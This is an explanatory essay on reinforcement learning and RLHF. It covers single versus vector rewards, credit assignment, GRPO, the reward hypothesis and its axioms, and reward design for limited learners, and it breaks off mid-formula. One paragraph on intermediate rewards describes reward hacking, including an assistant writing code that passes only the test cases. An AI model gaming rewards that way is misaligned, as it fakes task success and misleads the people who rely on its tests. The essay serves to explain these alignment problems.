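# Single reward signals, local feedback and the limits of RLHF as an alignment method

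## What reward and feedback mean for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. Since 2022, developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, have relied on a variant called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains a model using a reward learned from people's comparisons of the model's outputs. RLHF is among the best-known methods of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

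Researchers dispute whether RLHF alone can align a model. One criticism is that it reduces the judgment of everything the model did to a single number. This criticism is harder to assess than it looks, because "a single reward signal" can mean at least four different things.

### An agent that learns only "pass" or "fail"

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a function that sorts invoices by due date. The assistant writes forty lines, and a test program runs them and returns only pass or fail. If the code fails, nobody tells the assistant which line is wrong or shows it a working version.

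*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows how text generation fits the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The language model is the agent, and each action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. The context is everything the model reads when it acts: the user's request, the tokens it has already written and, in longer tasks, records of earlier attempts. The policy is the rule that turns this context into a probability for every possible next token. The network's weights, its trained numerical parameters, determine the rule. LLaMA, one of the models the paper cites, picks each token from a vocabulary of 32,000.

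Behaviour can therefore change because the weights change, which alters the policy for every later request, or because the same policy receives a different context as input.

An agent's return is the sum of its rewards from a given moment to the end of the task. Often a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, making the sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. For the invoice function, every token earns 0 except the last, which earns 1 if the function passes the test and 0 if it fails. Without discounting, the return equals that final reward. Training aims to raise the expected return, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be described as maximising it.

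### Judging an attempt and correcting it

A pass or fail is evaluative feedback, which measures how good the attempt was. Instructive feedback shows what the agent should have done, as when a senior programmer rewrites a faulty line. The agent can copy the corrected line, but after a bare fail it has to vary its program and try again without knowing where to start. Even a pass doesn't show whether a better program exists, since a slow and clumsy one may pass too.

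Instruction requires somebody to know the right answer. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out that people can evaluate behaviour they can't perform well themselves. Methods that infer a reward from human demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Chaudhari and colleagues use humour as an example. No one can write down a formula for a funny reply, so a developer can either train the model to imitate funny replies or infer from people's reactions what they find funny and train the model towards that. Developers usually do both, starting with imitation.

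Kaufmann and colleagues use "RLHF" broadly. The feedback types they list include comparisons, rankings, scores and simple approval or disapproval, which are all evaluative. They also include corrections and advice about actions, which are instructive, and natural language, which can be either. The pipeline that made RLHF famous limits people to comparisons, but under the broader definition they can also instruct the agent.

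### Which step deserves the credit?

Suppose the invoice function failed because line 31 compares dates as if they were ordinary text. The other thirty-nine lines were fine, but the failing result applies to all forty. Credit assignment means finding out which parts or earlier actions were responsible for an outcome. This involves tracing the failure back in time to a particular line or a decision made ten minutes earlier, and also identifying which components caused it. If the assistant consists of a planner, a coder and a tester, any of the three may be at fault, and millions of weights inside each contributed to the result.

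*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, reports that an answer to an easy mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, and an answer to a hard competition problem takes between 10,000 and more than 30,000. Assistants that edit files and run commands produce far longer records. They averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one set-up cited in the survey, which used tasks from a software-engineering benchmark. If the only reward comes at the end and the attempt fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

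In principle, one can measure an action's credit by returning to the exact situation before it, substituting a different action, running both versions to the end under the same conditions, and averaging the difference in reward over many such pairs. Zhang shows that this estimate is unbiased when the replay restores the earlier situation exactly, including its hidden parts.

A written log can lack the information needed to judge an action. Suppose an assistant restarted a server in half of its runs, every run passed, and the restarts happened exactly when some unrecorded condition held. Restarting may have rescued those runs and would have been harmless in the others, or it may have been unnecessary in those runs and would have wrecked the others. Both explanations fit the logs equally well, so the logs can't show whether restarting deserves credit or blame.

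Developers can also add rewards along the way, such as a bonus whenever the program compiles. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that such additions often reward behaviour that merely tends to accompany success. An empty function, for example, compiles without doing the task. They cite agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal. This is a case of reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Rewarding only the final result avoids this problem, though an assistant could still hack that reward by writing a program that handles only the test cases.

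### RLHF in three steps

RLHF supplies a reward for tasks where a test program can't judge the output. A program can check a sorting function, for example, but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model first writes two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict such choices. The trained reward model scores any reply, giving higher scores to replies that people would probably prefer. The language model then answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

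Chaudhari and colleagues observe that RLHF assumes that a numerical score can represent the user's objective and that a neural network can approximate that score. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI's InstructGPT established it in 2022 as a standard way to fine-tune language models.

Separating the reward model from the policy lets developers evaluate the reward model on its own and lets the agent practise on episodes no human has labelled, as Kaufmann and colleagues mention. The drawback is that people no longer judge the answers directly in the last step, and a network trained on their earlier judgements does so instead.

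PPO also addresses credit assignment to some degree. It trains a value function alongside the policy to estimate the expected return from each point in the text. Comparing results with these estimates gives each token an advantage, which measures how much better that token was than the average choice at that point. So even with one score per answer, the training signal can vary from token to token. Zhang notes that researchers still debate how good the estimates are for language models.

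### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with a program, called a verifier, that sets the reward. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, R1's answers average about 23,000 tokens, according to Zhang, and each answer receives a single reward at the end.

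R1's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO does without the value function. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Attempts above the average get a positive advantage and attempts below it a negative one, as *DeepDiver* (2025), a paper on training models to search the web, explains. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for pass-or-fail rewards:

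advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the assistant writes the invoice function eight times and two versions pass. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing version gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If seven of the eight had passed, each passing version would have gotten only about +0.38, and the one failure about −2.65. The reward for passing is 1 in both cases, but the weight update depends on how unusual each result is within its group. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

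The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per prompt than PPO, because GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage entirely by comparing it with the other attempts. It also says that GRPO and verifiable rewards are separate choices, since the algorithm can equally use scores from a reward model.

In its standard form, GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. When the invoice function fails, the update therefore makes the thirty-nine correct lines less likely along with the faulty line 31. Zhang calls this shared advantage a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter attempts. Individual weights still change by different amounts. In the update rule that *DeepSeekMath* derives, the advantage multiplies the change in the weights that would make each token more likely, and that change differs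 by token and by weight. A further term, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy, also varies by token.

### Four questions inside one phrase

The assistant trained with GRPO on pass-or-fail tests has a single reward signal in four senses: its reward is one number, every token of an attempt receives the same value, one team wrote the tests, and all the learning goes into the weights. Each of these features can change independently of the others.

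A scalar reward is a single number for how good an outcome was. If the team measures running time as well as correctness, and the agent learns from the two results separately, the reward is a vector, with one number for each objective. Using more measures doesn't necessarily mean that more people had a say, since the same manager may have chosen both. If an engineer combines the results before the agent learns from them, for example by weighting correctness at 80 per cent and speed at 20 per cent, the reward is a scalar again.

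**Which parts and steps receive it?** A shared reward goes unchanged to every part of a system or every member of a team. Local feedback is specific to one part, step or objective. It can also be a scalar, such as a mark out of ten for each edit an assistant makes. *TAMTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to handle long documents over several turns, lists the usual ways of producing such marks. Some methods train a critic or a process reward model, a network that grades intermediate steps, and others use a language model as a judge. Monte Carlo methods simulate the rest of the task from a given step to see how it turns out, and counterfactual methods estimate what that step contributed. *TAMTRL* criticizes most of these methods as resource-intensive, since they are complex or need additional models.

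A reward can come from a test written by one programmer or from a reward model trained on the comparisons of a thousand people. Both return a single number, and it is impossible to tell from the number alone which of them produced it. Verifiable rewards also depend on people, since somebody decides what the tests check. For Kaufmann and colleagues, RLHF differs from ordinary reinforcement learning largely in timing, because people define and refine the objective during training instead of a designer fixing it in advance.

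When the assistant's weights are frozen, the test program can still provide feedback by adding a line to the context after each attempt, such as "seven of ten tests passed." The assistant reads the score along with its earlier code and writes another version, which may do better. This is history adaptation, a change in behaviour that comes from what the agent has in its context or memory while its weights stay fixed. Weight-updating RL would use the same score to change the weights, so the assistant would keep what it learned even if the record were deleted. With history adaptation, deleting the record returns the assistant to its original behaviour.

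A reward signal can be single in several independent ways, so fixing one can leave the others unchanged. Grading every step of the assistant's work may help it find line 31, but it won't help a user whose idea of good code the graders don't share. Recruiting raters from more countries may help that user but won't help the assistant find line 31.

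## Can one number express every goal?

If the team that tests the invoice function combines correctness and running time into one score, training can raise that score. But better raters and finer grading of steps won't help if no single score could capture what the team wanted.

### Two claims about reward

Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004, holds that one number can express every goal. It claims that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization of the expected value" of a summed scalar reward. The expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and this averaging causes the problem that is hardest to resolve.

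*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, 2021) makes the more ambitious claim that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to learn to see, plan and cope with people, because it couldn't keep the kitchen clean without those abilities.

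One can accept either claim and reject the other. Every goal might have a matching reward even if agents trained on those rewards never become very capable, and a simple reward in a rich world might produce intelligence even if some human goals have no matching reward. The reward hypothesis matters more for alignment because a developer wants the agent to pursue a particular goal, not just to be intelligent.

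### Goals as preferences over histories

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are records of observations and actions, such as everything a coding assistant read and did on one job. Because chance plays a part, the goal must also rank lotteries over histories, such as a 70 per cent chance of a working program and a 30 per cent chance of a crash. Each policy produces such a lottery in a given environment. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery ranks at least as high for every run beyond some length. The ranking may be the agent's own or that of a designer who observes things the agent can't.

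Four of the conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who proposed them as axioms of rational choice.

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy both matter, but neither is better and they aren't equal |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, cocoa over tea |
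| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same C, in the same proportion, keeps their order | An apple over a banana, but a coin flip for banana or chocolate over one for apple or chocolate |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance of a death, however small, for a faster delivery |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some function u assigns each history a number, its utility, so that the preferred lottery always has the higher average utility. Only the scale and zero point of u are arbitrary, as with temperature.

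That is already close to a scalar reward. Write t for a transition, meaning one observation and one action, and h·t for the history h followed by t. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can define the reward for t as the utility it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The sum of these rewards over a run is the utility of the whole history, but each reward may depend on everything that happened before it. Suppose the assistant should back up a database exactly once. The first backup earns 1 and the second earns -1, so whoever gives the reward has to know whether a backup already exists. For more complicated goals, keeping the necessary record may be impossible for any real agent or observer.

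Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest experience. To get one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Put the same transition t in front of two lotteries A and B. The axiom requires that the advantage of A over B shrinks by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, and otherwise stays as it was. In terms of utility:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

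If γ(t) is 1, for example, and two histories are equally likely, the agent doesn't care which of them t delays. Now let A be a history h and B the empty history, whose utility is zero, and write r(t) for the utility of t on its own. The equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they can be represented by a reward r and a discount γ, where a history is worth the reward for its first step plus γ times the worth of the rest. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a γ of 1 throughout gives the undiscounted sum of rewards.

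The backup goal violates temporal γ-indifference. Making a backup is better than not making one if none exists, but worse if one was made earlier. No γ between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference in this way. The axiom therefore excludes goals in which an earlier event changes which later event is better, unless the latest observation reveals that earlier event.

### A limit on average risk

The backup goal fails only because memory is missing. Some other goals violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and a longer memory doesn't help with those. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) gives the example of an animal that should gather food while keeping its risk within a budget.

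For example, suppose a risky action brings 1 unit of food and 1 unit of risk, a safe action brings neither, and average risk must not exceed one half. An animal that takes the risky action with probability p gets p units of food and p units of risk on average, so the best policy is to take it half the time.

Suppose we try to express that goal with the reward food − λ·risk, where λ is the weight given to risk. The risky action earns 1 − λ and the safe one earns 0. The animal does best by always taking the risk if λ is below 1, and by never taking it if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every policy earns 0, including always taking the risk, so the half-and-half mixture is never strictly best. The same holds for any other scalar reward. If the risky action earns a and the safe one earns b, a mixture earns a weighted average of a and b, which can't exceed the larger of them.

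The goal violates Independence. Certain safety ranks above certain risk, because certain risk breaks the limit. But if each option is mixed half and half with safety, the order reverses. Safety is unchanged, while the risky option becomes the ideal policy, with risk at one half and some food. The goal also violates Continuity. Safety ranks between the ideal policy and certain risk, but no mixture of those two is exactly as good as safety, because adding any amount of certain risk to the ideal policy breaks the limit. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate both violations in a small environment with four histories, although their Continuity example mistakenly treats a history that satisfies the constraint as breaking it.

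Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that folding limits into a single reward can fail even with the ideal penalty weight for each limit. People are tempted to try it because the well-understood theory of these problems supplies those weights. With them, the right policy maximises the combined reward, but so do policies that break the limit or leave some of the allowance unused. In the food example the ideal weight is λ = 1. The algorithm that Szepesvári motivates keeps adjusting the weight while the policy learns, raising it whenever the agent exceeds the limit. At each moment the agent maximises a scalar, but the scalar changes, and the algorithm has to track risk separately to know how to change it. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, consider a wider class of goals, which depend in a curved (convex) way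 on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, and show that no reward fixed over time can express them.

A fixed penalty per unit of risk works better when situations differ than in the two-action example. Suppose the animal meets four equally common sites offering 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of food, each at 1 unit of risk. The best policy within the limit is to forage at the two richest sites, and a penalty of 2.5 makes that policy strictly best, without any randomizing. But the right penalty depends on the sites as well as the goal. If a good season adds 4 units of food to every site, the same penalty makes the animal forage everywhere, at twice the permitted risk. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves the related result that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

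A limit on the risk in each history works differently from a limit on the average. Suppose the animal makes ten choices in a season and must never take more than five risks in any season. It gets a reward of 1 for each of its first five risks, −6 for the sixth, and 0 for any after that. Every season that breaks the limit then totals −1, which is worse than even a season without food, and the best seasons contain exactly five risks. This reward requires a count of past risks, but it satisfies all four of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. However, because the penalty is finite, it can be outweighed by food. If chance could force a sixth risk on the animal, the animal would accept a small probability of that in return for enough food.

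### When the reward sees only the latest step

Abel and colleagues ask what a designer, Alice, can convey to a learning agent, Bob, with a Markov reward alone. Alice's task may be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of sequences of states and actions. They prove that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

The main example has two states that Bob visits in turn, with two actions available in each. Alice accepts only policies that take different actions in the two states. Whatever the reward, a policy's value is the sum of what it earns in each state. The first action earns x₁ in the first state and y₁ in the second, and the second action earns x₂ and y₂. Alice wants x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁ to be the highest values. But these two values have the same total as x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂, so the two policies she rejects must be just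 as good.

An editor who accepts British or American spelling, but not a mixture, has a goal with a similar structure. So does someone who wants a robot to pick any direction and keep going that way, an example Abel and colleagues give.

Such tasks also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies differed more from one another. Their algorithm efficiently finds a reward whenever one exists and otherwise reports that none does, but it needs a full description of the environment, which Alice seldom has.

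Several numbers can express some goals that one number cannot. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) gives Bob a vector reward and accepts any policy whose total on each component clears a threshold. In the two-state example, action 1 earns (0, 0) and action 2 earns (1, −1), with thresholds of 2 and −8 and a discount factor of 0.9. Because the second total is always the negative of the first, a policy passes only if its first total is between 2 and 8. Always taking action 1 gives a first total of 0, and always taking action 2 gives 10, so both fail. Only the policies Alice wants pass, with first totals of about 4.7 and 5.3.

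The second component is the first with its sign changed, so it gives Bob no extra information about the world. The improvement comes from keeping the total between a lower and an upper limit instead of maximising it.

Miura proves that thresholds of this kind can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from any unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy leads to exactly the same pattern of behaviour as an unacceptable one. However, the proof allows up to one reward component for every unacceptable policy, and an environment with only four states and three actions already has 81 deterministic policies. Miura shows that a suitable vector exists but gives no algorithm for checking the conditions, and no practical designer would write dozens of rewards to exclude policies one at a time.

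### Weighted sums and strict priorities

Silver and colleagues recognised that agents have several objectives, but argued that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of them and that a general method is better than a collection of special ones. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that vectors are the more general case. A scalar is a vector with one component, so a method for vectors also handles scalars, while the reverse isn't true.

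They also object that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose one version of the invoice program scores 10 for speed and 0 for readability, a second scores 0 and 10, and a balanced version scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced version's weighted score is always 4, while at least one of the others scores 5 or more. No choice of weights selects the balanced version, even though neither of the others beats it on both counts. It lies in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of options that can't improve on one objective without losing on another.

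A coin flip between the two extreme programs averages 5 on each score, which beats the balanced program if only averages matter. But the average doesn't help a programmer who has to maintain the single program the flip selects, because that program is always one of the extremes.

Vamplew and colleagues' other example is lexicographic ordering, in which one objective has absolute priority and a second only breaks ties. They state that no scalar can represent it. A large enough weight on the first objective does reproduce the order for a short list of outcomes, but only when no chance is involved. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for a fast delivery, 0 for a slow one and −1,000 for injuring someone. It will choose the fast route whenever the probability of injury is below 1 in 1,001. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero, so strict priority violates Continuity.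 *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for agents with such priorities. It is doubtful that anyone wants them in pure form, because a robot that refused every chance of injury could never make a delivery.

Vamplew and colleagues' most practical argument applies even if one number can express every goal. An agent that learns about speed and readability separately can adjust almost at once when its user starts to care more about readability, whereas one that has seen only the combined score has to learn again. They add that animals appear to balance several drives, and they contend that building general AI on a scalar reward would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. The mathematics alone doesn't establish that last claim, because a vector reward can also omit what matters.

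### Rescuing the single number

Defenders of scalar reward can enlarge the state to record more of the past. A "backup done" flag makes the backup goal expressible, and a record of the earlier action does the same for Alice's. Reward machines do this systematically by adding a component that tracks which stage of the task the agent has reached. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of policies that reward machines can express but Markov rewards can't. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen always or eventually, can also express this ordering, but it can't express another one that Markov rewards can. In RLHF, the reward model scores the whole reply once it is finished, so it can in principle reward consistent spelling.

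Memory also lets a scalar reward express some cautious behaviour. Bowling and colleagues imagine an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If variance is penalised heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A scalar reward can make that policy optimal if the state records the first number. A general aversion to variance is harder to express, because variance depends on the spread across runs, and a single history covers only one run.

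The single choice between food and safety has the same problem, because there is no past to remember. A designer can get around this by treating a thousand choices as one long history and rewarding the agent only if at most 500 were risky. The limit then applies within a history instead of to an average, so a scalar reward can express it. But the agent now has to keep count across a thousand choices and learn from a single reward at the end, which makes credit assignment much harder.

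A different defence is to record a vector and then apply a utility function to it. Scoring each version by the lower of its two marks gives 4, 0 and 0, which picks out the balanced program. This works because the function applies to each outcome before any averaging. Averaging first changes the goal: a coin flip between the extreme programs then scores 5 instead of 0. A limit on average risk also applies after averaging, and no utility assigned to individual histories can reproduce it.

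The most combative defence is that goals which violate the axioms are irrational, so it doesn't matter if one number can't express them. Suppose the animal flips its coin and the coin lands on "risk". If it applies its limit again, certain risk is over the limit and it should stay at home, so it can't follow its own plan. That seems a fair complaint about one choice by one agent. It has less force against the operator of a thousand cars who caps the fleet's average emissions, because the operator cares about the total and each car is a small part of it. But that operator's goal is about one long history, which takes us back to the previous repair.

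Human preferences don't reliably satisfy Independence either. In the Allais paradox, people prefer a certain prize to a slightly risky larger one, yet choose the larger prize when both are unlikely. Bowling and colleagues answer that people's goals are distinct from how they behave in pursuing them, so irrational behaviour doesn't show that the goals are irrational. This is reasonable when people recognise their choice as a mistake, but less convincing when they understand the axiom and stand by their choice.

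### Incomparable goals and the evolutionary critique

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) treats the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions that have shaped the field. The other two are that research should focus on environments rather than agents, and that learning means finding a solution, after which the agent can stop. The paper argues for abandoning those two and keeping the reward hypothesis with reservations. Its main reservation concerns Completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. There may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast. An agent still has to act when such goods conflict, so a designer who writes a scalar reward has to decide how much each is worth relative to the other, even though the original goal didn't specify this.

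Hamidi and Deacon take this further with an argument from evolution. They concede that a scalar reward can accommodate several drives, because a fixed function can combine them and the state can record when their relative importance changes. But they argue that an organism's ultimate "goal" is to persist and reproduce, which is a threshold to clear, not a quantity to maximise. Evolution fills different niches with different organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, and nothing ranks one above the other, so they conclude that Completeness fails.

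That inference is weak. Grass and grasshoppers may be incomparable, but no agent has to choose between being one or the other. A threshold does order outcomes, because all survivors rank above the dead and tie with each other, and completeness permits ties. A reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death expresses that ordering.

Hamidi and Deacon's argument against Independence is better, since it relies on limits to average risk. But their biological reason is that variables such as temperature have lethal limits. An animal dies when its own temperature goes too far, whatever the average over its many possible lives. That limit applies within a single history, so a history-dependent scalar can express it. They have a real example of a goal that a scalar can't express, but they haven't shown that organisms have goals of that kind.

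### Choosing a language for goals

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward to a language, which has a syntax (how expressions fit together) and a semantics (what they mean). A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so on Abel and Ho's account the meaning of the numbers is the ranking of policies they produce. Asking whether one number can express every goal is then like asking whether a language has words for everything its speakers might want to say.

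Languages for expressing goals also differ in how easy they are to use. Abel and Ho describe a rat that may want a large cheese and a small blue one, or the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the best path for each goal sends the rat straight to the large cheese, so it misses both small ones. Combining the goals before planning gets it all three. A useful language therefore has to let people combine goals before the agent plans, and rewards allow this because they can be added together.

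Abel and Ho compare goal languages and list constrained goals, lexicographic goals, and satisficing goals, which require only a good enough result, as more expressive than Markov reward. They also record whether each language supports dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that follow it. Markov rewards and constrained goals support it, lexicographic goals don't, and the answer for satisficing goals is unknown. Because Markov rewards support it, many existing planning and learning algorithms can use them directly.

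## Can one reward show an agent what is worth learning?

A reward can define success correctly and still give an agent almost nothing to learn from. Suppose an agent has to open a safe with a four-digit code and earns 1 for opening it and 0 otherwise. The reward matches the goal, but the agent may need 10,000 tries, because a wrong code earns 0 whether one digit is wrong or all four. If the dial clicked at each correct digit, the agent would need at most 40 tries to reach the same goal.

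Bowling and colleagues' axioms concern which policies a reward ranks highest, not how an agent with limited time finds them. Someone can therefore accept the reward hypothesis and still doubt that the reward that defines a goal is the right one to train on.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, keep two measures apart. Fitness is the score for an agent's whole life, and reward is the signal the agent learns from along the way. For a given agent and range of environments, they define the optimal reward r* as the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

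r* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history the agent produces while it learns from r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E averages over the environments. The definition doesn't require r* to resemble F.

In the first experiment, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps in a small grid of four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step it isn't hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty animal can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and let animals learn from scratch under each function.

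Many of these rewards beat every reward based on fitness alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for fed but thirsty, and 0.5 for fed and not thirsty. So a hungry animal lost an extra 0.04 per step if it was also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way, but when relieving thirst raised the reward too much, the animal didn't eat often enough.

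The experiment also shows that two rewards with the same goal can differ in how well an animal learns from them. A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 for being hungry favours the same behaviour as 1 and −0.05, since both are higher when the animal is fed. Yet the rewards that gave zero for hunger did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that exploration explains this. The animal's estimates of each action's value start near zero, so if the reward for hunger is negative, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, and it keeps trying new ones. A reward of zero for hunger doesn't have this effect.

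With enough time, the animal wouldn't need r*, because its learning algorithm eventually converges on the best policy and would discover from food alone that water is worth the trip. Finding r* also takes a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through simulated lifetimes and scored each one by fitness, which is itself a single number. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes earlier results of this kind as "weak mitigation" of limited computing power, meaning that helpful rewards exist. Evolution had time for a long search for them, but a developer can't usually train a large model thousands of times to compare rewards.

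The helpful reward also gives the agent a goal that the designer didn't have. The animal would keep avoiding thirst even in a world where thirst didn't stop it from eating.

### When getting closer leads the wrong way

A designer who wants to help an agent will usually reward progress towards the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, propose that rewarding progress towards most ambitious objectives doesn't show an agent how to reach them, because the steps that lead there may look like no progress, or like moving backwards.

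In their maze experiments, an evolutionary algorithm bred small neural networks to steer a robot, copying and altering the networks that scored best. One version gave higher scores to robots that finished closer to the goal, measured in a straight line. Another scored each robot by novelty, the average distance between its final position and the nearest final positions of other robots, past and present. A robot that stopped somewhere new scored well even if it was far from the goal. A third version selected networks at random.

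| Maze | Runs solved, rewarding closeness | Runs solved, rewarding novelty | Runs solved, random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

Even on the medium maze, novelty search was about three times faster, testing an average of 18,274 robots, compared with 56,334 for search that rewarded closeness to the goal. The hard maze has dead ends that run close to the goal. Robots that drove into them outscored robots that had started along the real route, so selecting by score favoured the dead ends and did no better than chance.

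The open maze shows how much novelty search depends on its surroundings. Without the outer walls, a robot can always be novel by wandering into the empty space in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. The method also depends on how people define novelty. When the researchers measured novelty only by distance from the goal, just 11 of 40 runs succeeded on the hard maze, because spots on opposite sides of the maze counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal.

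These results aren't evidence against using a single number, since novelty is also one number per robot. Closeness failed because it was a poor measure of progress. A designer with a map could have measured the distance along the corridors, which wouldn't have misled the search. But that designer would already know the route and hardly need the search, and nobody has such a map for an unsolved problem in mathematics.

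### Curiosity and learning progress

An agent can also receive a reward for exploring during its lifetime. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace this approach to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced an imitation of curiosity into reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and part of its reward depends on how the prediction turns out.

The simplest rule rewards the agent for prediction error, on the theory that surprises are worth investigating. But an agent in a room with a television showing static will watch it forever, because static is unpredictable. A better rule rewards learning progress, the fall in prediction error over time. Suppose the agent's error on the static is 0.9 both before and after an hour of watching, but its error at a piano falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in an hour. Progress is 0 for the television and 0.3 for the piano.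 Once the agent can predict every note, the piano gives no more reward and the agent moves on.

Singh and colleagues' second experiment shows why an agent might need something like this. An animal could find food only by opening a box and eating on the very next step. In one condition, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the animal did during that time could increase its fitness. The best of the 54,000 reward functions searched penalized a hungry animal less for a half-open box than for a closed one, at −0.01 a step instead of −0.05. Animals with that reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes. Once food appeared, they immediately began gathering it at a nearly constant rate, while animals with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn to get food from the boxes.

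But the search selected that reward because it led to good results in the end. A general reward for learning progress doesn't guarantee that what the agent learns will be useful. An agent could receive the same bonus for steadily improving its predictions of the pattern of cracks in a wall as for learning to open boxes. Curiosity helps an agent start learning when it receives no task reward, but the task reward is still needed to determine which discoveries matter.

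### How much a pass or fail can tell

A third argument against learning from the task reward alone counts information. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If an attempt passes with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

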